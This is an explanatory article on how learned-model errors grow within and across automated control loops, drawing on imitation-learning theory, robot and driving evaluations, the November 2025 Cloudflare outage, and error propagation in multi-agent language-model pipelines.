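# Cascading model errors in coupled automated control loops

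## Control loops, learned models and systemic risk

A control loop is a cycle in which a system measures its surroundings, decides, acts and measures again. Thermostats, cruise control and power-station regulators all work this way, and for most of their history engineers wrote their rules by hand. Many loops now contain a learned model, a component whose behaviour its designers fitted to data instead. Such models interpret camera images for cars, forecast demand for electricity grids and help set insulin doses. The practice is common enough that nine security agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance on it in December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.

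Learned models, like all components, make errors. A control loop can absorb an error or amplify it, and links between loops can carry it far from where it began. A few quantities determine which of these happens, and the example of a single car on a motorway is enough to introduce them.

### One loop, step by step

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the car ahead. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the driver has chosen a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres at that speed. The car ahead slows to 28 metres per second.

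A radar measures the distance as 44 metres. Software combines this with earlier readings to estimate that the gap is 44 metres and shrinking by 2 metres every second. The controller compares the estimate with the 45-metre target and decides how hard to brake, and the brakes act. A new measurement shows the effect of the braking only after a delay, because the brakes and the computation take time and a trend takes several readings to establish. The cycle then starts again.

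Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020), in *openACC*, a public database of road and track tests of 11 commercial adaptive cruise control systems, cite an earlier test in which the controller took about 1.1 seconds to react. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second, the gap shrinks by another 2.2 metres in that time. In the team's own first road tests, the driver of the following car sometimes felt discomfort because the system responded late.

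### Four places for a learned model

A learned model can take over any of these steps, or watch over all of them.

A learned model can be the **sensor**, turning raw readings into an estimate of the surroundings. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses systems in which a neural network produces the estimate and a conventional controller acts on it. The controller has no other information, so an error in the estimate directly affects its action. The paper represents the network as a probability distribution that gives, for each true state, how often the network outputs each possible estimate. It uses a separate distribution for each environmental condition, since a network's performance in one condition may be a poor guide to its performance in another. An error in this role contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe,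 Arizona, in 2018. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the perception system of an Uber test car kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, who was walking a bicycle across the road, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

A **forecaster** estimates a system's future state. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) gives the example of an artificial pancreas, which predicts a diabetic patient's blood glucose 30 minutes ahead and sets the insulin pump accordingly. If the forecast is wrong, the pump doses for a glucose level that does not occur. According to AEMO's *AI in Power Systems*, the Australian market operator uses a model of forecast uncertainty to set reserves, the spare generating capacity that covers unexpected events. If the model underestimates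 the uncertainty, the grid has too little spare capacity, and nobody notices until such an event occurs. Sometimes a person decides whether to act on a model's output. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give control-room staff recommendations in real time.

As a **controller**, the model chooses the action itself. The National Academies describe racing drones whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) analyses a complication specific to this role, which is that the network's actions change the conditions under which its training data arose.

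The last role is the **alarm or monitor**, which sits beside the loop and flags problems. According to SecurityWeek, the joint guidance gives the example of models trained on sensor and actuator data to identify significant deviations. A project for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed algorithms on 5.8 million synthetic control-room alarms and then tested them on real ones, partly to forecast how many alarms operators would soon face. A missed alarm does harm only when something else has already gone wrong, so errors in this role are easy to overlook in normal operation.

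### Gain and delay

Gain is the size of a disturbance leaving a component divided by its size on entering. The disturbance shrinks if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the car's loop, one full cycle can be treated as the component. If the gap is 10 metres too long and each cycle corrects half of the measured error, 5 metres remain after one cycle and 2.5 after two, so the gain is 0.5. In general, if each cycle makes a correction of *k* times the error, the next error is (1 − *k*) times the last. At *k* = 2.5, the gap goes from 10 metres too long to 15 metres too short, then to 22.5 metres too long, so the gain is 1.5. Ten cycles at a gain of 0.5 reduce the error to about a thousandth of its original size, while ten at 1.5 multiply it by about 58.

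A controller designed for *k* = 1 will have *k* = 2.5, a value no designer would choose, if its model underestimates the effect of the brakes and engine by a factor of 2.5.

Delay makes the problem worse. If each correction uses the measurement from one cycle earlier, the next error equals the present error minus *k* times the previous one.

| Share corrected per cycle (*k*) | Delay | Gap error in metres, cycle by cycle |
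|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 |
| 1 | none | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2.5 | none | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.8, 50.6 |
| 0.5 | one cycle | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.3 |
| 1 | one cycle | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| 1.2 | one cycle | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 |

Without delay, a correction of *k* = 1 removes the error exactly. With one cycle of delay, the same correction makes the car swing back and forth forever, because the controller is still correcting an error that is already gone. The error dies out only if *k* is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with one cycle of delay, and below about 0.62 with two.

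The same trade-off holds when correction is continuous. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) models a person adjusting a tap whose water takes *d* seconds to arrive. The temperature changes at a rate of −*k* times the temperature error *d* seconds ago. It settles smoothly if *kd* is below 1/e (about 0.37), swings before settling if *kd* is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), and never settles if *kd* is above π/2. If this equation described the car, with a delay of 1.1 seconds, smooth behaviour would require *k* below about 0.33 per second, so a 10-metre error would call for a closing speed of at most 3.3 metres per second. Doubling the delay would halve that speed. A real car also has to accelerate and brake, which adds lag, so the true limits are tighter.

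Engineers often use "gain" for *k* itself, the strength of the correction. The University of Cambridge's *Process Control*, a student laboratory sheet based on a shower heater, uses the word this way when it aims to show that more gain improves control, up to a point. In the sense defined above, the gain of the whole cycle first falls and then rises as the correction gets stronger.

### Model error, software fault, system failure

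Three things can go wrong in a control loop that uses a learned model, and people easily confuse them. A model error is the difference between the model's output and the correct output for that situation. A software fault is code that departs from its specification. A system failure is an outcome the system as a whole was meant to prevent, such as a collision or a blackout.

Any of them can occur without the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) discusses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which had no learned model in the relevant part. As its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The software treated these as a sign of touchdown, as its programmers had been told to expect, and shut the engines down too early. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had overlooked how the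 two would interact.

A model's accuracy on a test set is, by itself, a poor guide to the safety of the control loop around it, which also depends on the loop's delay and on whatever else can stop the machine. A car's perception network might measure every distance correctly, yet the car will still oscillate if the controller corrects too strongly for the delay, and improving the network would not help. A warehouse cart whose camera misses one obstacle in fifty can still be safe if it moves at walking pace and stops when its bumper touches anything. A Lund University lecture on control lists making good systems from bad components among the chief powers of feedback.

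### Coupling and slack

Control loops are coupled when the state of one affects another, for example through shared roads, prices, data or power. *Simulations of World of Showers B* shows that coupling just two loops can keep both from settling at their targets. Two people shower from the same hot water supply, and each wants 25 °C. When one turns up the heat, the other's water cools, and the other responds. In the simulation, both temperatures keep fluctuating, at times to almost 35 °C and at times below 20 °C, with one shower hot while the other is cold.

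Tight coupling leaves little slack, so a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Time is the main factor, and AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a page from a US health agency, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has begun. Dulac and colleagues describe air traffic control as deliberately loosely coupled, because it divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

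On a road, the slack is the gap between vehicles. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) reports how this gap grows with speed in commercial systems. At 30 metres per second, its fitted lines give a gap of about 31 metres for one system at its shortest setting and about 81 metres for a Tesla Model S at its longest. If the car ahead hits something and stops almost at once, a follower with a reaction time of 1.1 seconds would travel 33 metres before starting to brake. It would already have crashed if it started from the shorter gap, but would have 48 metres left if it started from the longer one. A controller error that delayed braking by another half second would use up 15 of those 48 metres, but would make no difference at the shorter gap because the crash would happen before braking began in either case.

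Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails through links between its parts, rather than through separate failures adding up. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes this as a central danger of AI in critical infrastructure, where small disruptions can escalate into system-level outages, often with electricity and communications as the hubs. The paper makes an argument about governance and does not measure how often this happens.

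### Average harm, worst cases and the baseline

Two hypothetical regions each have 100 electrical substations. In the first, every substation has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the rest. In the second, all 100 substations have a 1% chance of failing together in any year, and they never fail separately. Both regions lose one substation a year on average.

| | Separate failures | Joint failure |
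|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 1 substation | 1 substation |
| Years with no loss | 37% | 99% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | 4.4 substations | 100 substations |
| Chance that a ten-year record shows no loss | 0.004% | 90% |

Simultaneous failures usually do more harm than the same number of separate ones, so the second region is riskier. The two would be equally risky if harm simply added up. When one substation fails, its neighbours can lend crews and spare parts and perhaps carry some of the load, but they can't help if they have failed too. As the last row shows, experience can mislead here, because the second region will most likely have a perfect record after ten years.

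A learned model's safety should be compared with that of the arrangement it replaces, whether human work or conventional automation. Dulac and colleagues argue that safety should be compared by accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, but much of the evidence about automated systems does not meet that standard. The National Academies note that companies testing self-driving cars have reported more than 3,000 crashes in the United States since reporting became compulsory in 2021. It is impossible to tell from that count whether the risk rose or fell without knowing the distance driven, the severity of the crashes and the record of human drivers on similar roads. How a system compares with humans also depends on the conditions. The racing drones that beat the Swiss champion lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track.

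Assessing the systemic risk from learned models therefore means asking whether coupled loops that use them cause more harm than the baseline, on average or in the worst cases, for the same activity, period and range of conditions. Learned models can reduce the average harm while making the worst cases more likely. Suppose they halve the first region's separate failures, from 1% to 0.5% per substation a year, but share a flaw that has a 0.2% chance each year of taking down all 100 substations at once. The expected loss falls from 1 substation a year to 0.7, but the chance of losing every substation in the same year rises from practically nothing to 1 in 500.

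## How a model's error grows inside one loop

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its error on test data, which is recorded data kept out of its training. When a model controls something, its actions help determine which situations it meets next, and they can lead to situations that its training data did not cover. The test leaves out this effect because somebody else was in control when the data was recorded.

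A model can learn to steer a car from recordings of good drivers. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so almost every recorded image shows the road from there. When the model is tested on recordings, steering slightly too far left on one image adds only one small error, because the next image still comes from the human's drive. On the road, the same mistake moves the car, so the next image comes from a few centimetres further left. That image resembles the training data a little less, so the model's next error may be larger.

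### Small errors, repeated

A one-line formula captures the main possibilities:

e(t + 1) = a · e(t) + d

Here e(t) is the car's distance from its proper path after t steps, d is the new error that the model adds at each step, and a is the gain of one full cycle, as in the cruise-control example. The table uses e(0) = 0 and d = 1.

| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
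| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 209 | 2,610 |

When a is below 1, the error levels off at d/(1 − a), where the loop removes as much error in each step as the model adds. At a = 0.9, that level is 10. At a = 1.05, the error keeps growing and passes 200 at the fiftieth step.

A more accurate model helps far less in the second case. At a = 0.9, halving d halves the final error from 10 to 5. At a = 1.05, the error still grows without limit, but it passes 200 after 63 steps instead of 50.

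A test on recorded data mostly measures *d*. It can leave *a* almost unmeasured, because *a* depends on how the model responds when the car is already off course, and recordings of good drivers contain few such moments. The formula also simplifies real loops, where both numbers change with the situation and the growth stops at the latest when the car leaves the road or a backup controller takes over.

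### Imitation and the square of the horizon

In imitation learning, a controller learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a model to the expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the harm from the model's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

Suppose the controller picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, and the task lasts T steps. The expected number of mistakes is Tε on recorded data, but it can be as high as T²ε in operation. The chance of a first mistake is about ε at each step, and a controller that never returns to situations the expert meets may then make a mistake at every remaining step, of which there can be nearly T.

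*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which the growth actually is quadratic while ε is small. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output, so one error can cause more in the items that follow. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sequence of 100 items, the model makes 0.1 mistakes on average when it receives correct items. By the paper's formula, it makes 4.7 on average when it receives its own outputs. The upper limit, T²ε, is 10.

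The same paper proposes a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a controller on the expert's recordings. They then run this controller and record the situations it gets into, and the expert gives the right action for each. The engineers add these corrections to the data, train a new controller on all of it, and repeat.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learned controller itself visits. If an expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the total extra cost can again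 grow with T².

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A controller that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because they were too similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the controller trained without corrections often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further back, so the recordings had no examples of getting free.

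DAgger needs an expert who keeps answering questions, which can be expensive or impossible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training on recordings alone can keep the extra cost from growing with the square of the horizon, if engineers use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost then grows at most in proportion to the horizon, and doesn't grow with it at all if the total cost of the task has a fixed ceiling. Under the same assumptions, DAgger-style corrections bring no further improvement in the worst case.

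One of those assumptions is that some model in the class considered reproduces the expert exactly. Another is that the same model acts at every step of the task. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the loss of performance did not increase with the length of the task in either.

A limit based on ε, the fraction of steps at which the model picks the wrong action, is useful for systems that choose from a list, such as the next word or the next move in a game. It gives no useful guarantee for a steering angle, because only an exact match counts as correct. A model that has to output 2.31 degrees may output 2.30, which counts as an error however close it is. The model is then wrong at practically every step, so ε is near 1.

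### Exponential growth in a stable system

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles and motor forces. In its setting, a fixed rule unknown to the learner determines a machine's next state from its present state and the control action. The learner has only an expert's recordings, each H steps long, and cannot try actions on the machine or ask the expert for more.

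Everything else about the setting is favourable. The expert's actions are deterministic and vary smoothly with the state. The machine is exponentially stable both without control and under the expert's control, so the effect of a nudge dies away at least as fast as some constant times ρ^t, with ρ below 1. One might expect small imitation errors to die away too.

The core of the proof is a pair of machines that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Each has two deviations, x and y, that should be zero, and two control actions, u and v. With the paper's free parameter set to 0.4, the rules are:

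- Machine A: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, and next y = −0.6x + 0.2y + v
- Machine B: next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, and next y = 0.2y + v

Without control, both machines return to zero. In Machine A, x would grow by 40% a step on its own, but a positive x drives y below zero, and a negative y pulls x back down.

Each machine has its own expert. Expert A applies u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x. Expert B applies u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0. Each expert brings x to zero in one step on its own machine.

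Now suppose the recordings start with x at zero. Both experts then do the same thing, u = −0.6y and v = 0, and on both machines x stays at zero while y shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at each step. Nothing in the recordings shows which machine it is, or what to do if x ever leaves zero.

A learner that matches the recordings has to copy u = −0.6y. This rule cancels the effect of y on x, including the part that kept machine A stable, so the learner must add a correction, ax, which makes its rule u = ax − 0.6y. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a on machine A and by −0.9 + a on machine B. Machine A is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and machine B only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of a satisfies both conditions, and the best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the magnitude of x grow by 15% per step on both machines.

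| Control rule | Size of x on machine A after 20 steps | Size of x on machine B after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Expert A's | 0 | 17 million |
| Expert B's | 17 million | 0 |
| Best compromise | 16 | 16 |

*All values start from x = 1 and y = 0.*

The growth starts only once x is nonzero. In the full construction, half of the runs begin in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly from a finite number of recordings. The learner's small error there moves x away from zero at the first step, and this deviation then grows.

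Simchowitz and colleagues use this to prove a general theorem. Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve in the situations the expert encounters, and let H be the number of steps. For any learning method that returns a smooth controller of a simple kind, there is at least one stable machine on which the error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If the machine may be unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor becomes 2^H, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid it.

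The theorem shows that a stable machine and an accurate imitator can form an unstable loop. That loop has its own value of a, and the machine's stability alone does not keep that value below 1. The theorem describes a worst case, so a typical robot may not behave this way.

The team also simulated a four-dimensional version, with 8,192 recordings for training, and measured how far the machine strayed in a direction the expert never moves. As a plain behaviour-cloning controller trained, its error on held-out recordings fell while its deviation in operation rose. Applying no control, or purely random control, produced larger deviations at first, but these did not build up because the machine's own stability kept removing them. In the end, both did better than every learned controller.

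That comparison measures only drift in one direction, on a system the team designed to be hard to imitate. A real robot that does nothing would avoid drift without doing its job.

### Ways to stop the growth

The theorem for stable machines covers only controllers that vary smoothly with the state, have no memory or clock, and use the same random variation, if any, in every state. The construction used to prove it no longer works if any one of these restrictions is dropped.

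The simplest example is a controller that acts at random. Suppose a machine multiplies its deviation x by the same factor at each step, either 2 or −2, and the controller's model does not specify which. Any fixed proportional correction fails for one of the two signs. If the controller instead chooses between u = 2x and u = −2x at random with equal probability, it has a 50% chance at each step of cancelling the deviation completely, and x then stays at zero. After ten steps, the chance that any deviation remains is about 1 in 1,000, but if one does remain, it is enormous.

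Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in stages, can vary their randomness with the state in this way. In the simulation, they strayed less than plain behaviour cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence and do not prove that diffusion policies are safe in general.

The problem also goes away if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Plain behaviour cloning then works, and the upper bound on its error grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially. In the example above, a few runs starting with x away from zero would have been enough to identify the machine.

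A follow-up paper by an overlapping team, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), proves guarantees for two common practices. The first is action chunking, in which a controller takes one reading, plans several actions and carries them all out before it takes another. If the machine is stable without control, fairly short chunks are enough to keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the task. The controller cannot react to its own deviation during a chunk, so wrong reactions cannot compound, and the machine's stability shrinks the deviation in the meantime. The proof assumes that the planned actions would be stable on some model of the machine, though that model may be wrong.

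Chunking lengthens the delay between measurement and correction, and delay made the car oscillate in the cruise-control example. Chunking still helps here because the correction is faulty and the machine settles without it. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous on a simulated running robot that is not stable without control. Robot arms are often better suited to chunking, since many have a fast inner controller that holds the arm at whatever position the learned model commands.

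For unstable machines, the paper recommends adding random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. The recordings must also include some runs without noise, because noise shifts the machine away from its normal path and the controller has to learn that path as well. With this mixture, the total error grows at most in proportion to the horizon.

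On the simulated running robot, this did about as well as DAgger while collecting all the data in one round. The guarantee requires the machine and the expert to respond smoothly, which not every system does. Zhang and colleagues note that random noise may be undesirable in delicate work such as highly dexterous manipulation.

### Recorded data against operation

All of this suggests that a controller's scores on recorded data could be a poor guide to its performance in closed-loop operation, where its actions affect what it sees next. Cowling (2026) tested this in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, using a low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of controller, one of them in two versions, on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the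 results of 930 attempts on the arm.

Within each type of controller, more demonstrations lowered errors and increased successes. Across types, however, controllers with larger errors tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, out of a maximum of +1. The controller with the lowest error in the study, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

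In 96% of its attempts, that controller never moved the arm. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the operator moved, so staying still was often the right answer in the opening frames. The pause always ends in a recording, but when the real arm stays still, the next camera image is nearly the same, so the controller keeps the arm still again. Removing the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The scores on recorded data had given no indication of this improvement.

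Part of the upside-down ranking comes from the way Cowling measured error. The controllers plan different numbers of steps ahead, from 24 to 100, and errors are larger for steps further in the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 both plan 50 steps, so they can be compared fairly. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never started. In attempts where the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

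In the SmolVLA attempts where the arm moved, lower error on the recorded data was strongly associated with higher success (a correlation of −0.81). The recorded-data score therefore reflected skill, but it did not detect the arm's failure to move, which demonstrations cannot contain. The study covers one task on one arm, so its exact figures may not carry over to other robots.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for driving systems that other teams had tested both on recordings and in a simulator. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no clear relation to the driving score in the simulator. Hydra-NeXt, for example, had a larger average error than UniAD (0.92 metres against 0.73) but a higher driving score (65.9 against 37.7). However, a different recorded-data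 score, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, was much more closely related to the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

So how well an error score predicts task success depends on which errors it counts. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) supports this for robot arms. Across 27 controllers, counting errors only at the moments that decide the task strengthened the rank correlation between error and success in simulation from −0.61 to −0.87.

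Even a good correlation across systems may not be enough to approve a software update, because approval depends on whether the new version is better than the last. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested this with updates to the driving planner PlanTF. The updated planner had a lower path error on recorded data than the original in 6 of 12 runs. It scored worse on all four closed-loop measures in all 12, although many of the declines were too small to rule out chance.

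## How an error passes from one model to the next

Many automated systems contain several learned models, and one model's output is often another's input. In a car, one model may estimate the distance to every point in a camera image, and a second may use those distances to find pedestrians. The second model was trained on the first one's outputs, including their usual errors, so it can make mistakes when those outputs change, even if they become more accurate.

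*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) represents such a system as a graph. Each point stands for a model, and an arrow from model *v* to model *w* means that *w* uses *v*'s output. Model *v* is then upstream of *w*, and *w* downstream of *v*. No path of arrows returns to the model it started from, so the graph describes a single pass through a control loop, from measurement to action.

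Engineers often train these models separately. Different teams may own them, some may come from outside suppliers, and one model may feed hundreds or thousands of others. A conventional software module has a specification, and engineers can safely improve the module as long as it still meets that specification. Learned models rarely have such a specification. Sculley and colleagues summarized the result as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

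### Improvements that backfire

Suppose a distance model always reads 2 metres short, and the braking model that uses it has learned to add 2 metres. If engineers correct only the distance model, the braking model will place every obstacle 2 metres too far away. Retraining the braking model solves this problem.

Wu and colleagues study a problem that can persist even after retraining, which they call a self-defeating improvement. Engineers replace an upstream model with one that has a lower error on its own test, then retrain every downstream model on the new outputs, using the same training method as before. The improvement is self-defeating if at least one downstream model still does worse on its own test than it did before the replacement.

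To explain how this can happen, the paper splits the downstream model's error, beyond the lowest error that any system could achieve, into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- The upstream error would remain even if the downstream model made the best possible use of the upstream output. It rises when an update removes information that the downstream model needs. A model that separates cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, but a second model can then no longer use its output to tell breeds apart.
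- The approximation error comes from the type of model that engineers chose downstream. If that model can only separate two classes with a straight line, it may do worse with more accurate inputs that call for a curve.
- The estimation error comes from limited training data. More accurate inputs may call for a more complicated rule, which the downstream model cannot learn from the examples it has.

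Retraining cannot restore missing information or make a linear model fit a curved relationship, and it removes the estimation error only if there are enough examples.

A downstream model that combines two upstream models can get worse when one of them improves. Suppose a car brakes if either of two detectors reports an obstacle. Detector A misses 10% of obstacles and detector B misses 5%, independently of each other, so both miss 0.5%. Engineers then replace A with a detector that misses only 5%, but these are the same obstacles that B misses. The car now misses 5% of obstacles, ten times as many as before, even though the new detector misses half as many as A did. Retraining the braking model does not help, because the new detector provides no information that B doesn't.

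### A test with cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. The upstream model estimates disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the two images. Distance equals a constant divided by the disparity. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 0.3 metres. A point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels, and the same error changes the estimated distance by 6 to 7 metres.

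The team trained the original upstream model to minimise errors in distance, which focused its training on faraway points. They trained the new version to minimise errors in disparity, which the test also measured. The average test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21 pixels, but only points within 20 metres improved, with their error falling from 1.32 to 1.21. The error rose from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres, and from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres.

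The team then trained two types of detector on the outputs of each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The last column shows their scores when they received the true disparities.

| Detector and task | Original upstream model | New upstream model | True disparities |
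|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Car detection became slightly worse with both detectors, probably because most cars are fairly far away, where the new disparity estimates were less accurate. More surprisingly, Point-RCNN lost almost seven points on pedestrians, even though the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved. The detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the team trained it on nearby pedestrians only, the new upstream model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

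Better upstream models often help, and the last column shows how much these detectors could gain from perfect input. But the average test error did not indicate that this update would do harm. Engineers can detect such harm only by retesting the downstream models after each upstream change.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

An error can also start in the data a model needs to run. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and software called a proxy handles each request. One part of the proxy uses a learned model to give requests a bot score, which indicates whether a person or a program sent them. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Because bots change their behaviour quickly, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

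At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions in a database so that users could see certain underlying tables (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the feature file did not specify which database to search, so it began returning entries from those tables as well. These duplicates increased the file from about 60 features to more than 200. The proxy had reserved memory for at most 200, so its bot module failed when it loaded the longer file. Customers' websites began to show errors at 11:28.

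The permission change was still spreading through the database cluster, so a file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had run the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the network, describes the same pattern. Internal errors rarely look like this, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down, which strengthened their suspicion.

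The failure also reached services that depended on the proxy. Workers KV, a data store, returned errors because requests to it passed through the proxy. Access, which controls logins to customers' own applications, relies on Workers KV and failed for most users. Many customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because Turnstile, the login page's check for human visitors, did not load.

At 13:05, engineers switched Workers KV and Access to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the errors. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and by 14:30 they had deployed a correct file worldwide. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

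The failure was a model error only on the old version of the proxy, where requests kept flowing but every one received a bot score of zero, which was wrong for every human visitor. Customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of people, while customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. On the new version, the software crashed, so the model produced no scores. Any component that could not handle an overlong list might have failed in the same way.

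A check on the file's length would have revealed the problem, but a test of the model's accuracy on recorded traffic would not have, because the model had learned nothing wrong. Cloudflare has since set out to check such files as strictly as it checks user input.

### Chains of language models

Since 2025, several teams have measured how errors pass between language-model agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal in steps. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three agents. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak filled these roles with eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each combination on 263 exam questions, for a total of 2,104 cases.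 The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Stage | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong after this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 (17.9%) |
| Executor | 101 of 377 (27%) | 11 of 1,727 (0.6%) | 287 (13.6%) |
| Critic | 78 of 287 (27%) | 19 of 1,817 (1.0%) | 228 (10.8%) |

Each later agent corrected about a quarter of the errors that reached it. Barrak reports much lower repair rates, 1% to 10%, because they are shares of all cases, most of which needed no repair.

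Whether another reviewer helps depends on how many errors are left. Let e be the share of wrong answers before a stage, r the share of those that the stage corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The share of wrong answers afterwards is

(1 − r) · e + h · (1 − e)

Adding a critic lowers the error rate e only if e is above h/(r + h). At the critics' rates, that threshold is about 4%, so adding such a critic to a system that is wrong less than 4% of the time would make it worse. The real threshold is probably higher, because the errors that remain in a good system tend to be harder to spot.

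Gemini alone answered 92.4% of the exam questions correctly. Of the eight chains, only the one with Gemini in all three roles did better, at 93.5%, a difference of three questions.

An agent may even abandon a correct answer because of what an earlier agent wrote. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested five models on five sets of tasks. In 2,667 cases, the model found the correct answer when given only the evidence for the task. When the researchers added a message from an upstream model, it got 297 of these cases wrong (11%), and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. They examined 82 such errors, and in 77 the model had repeated the upstream model's wrong answer.

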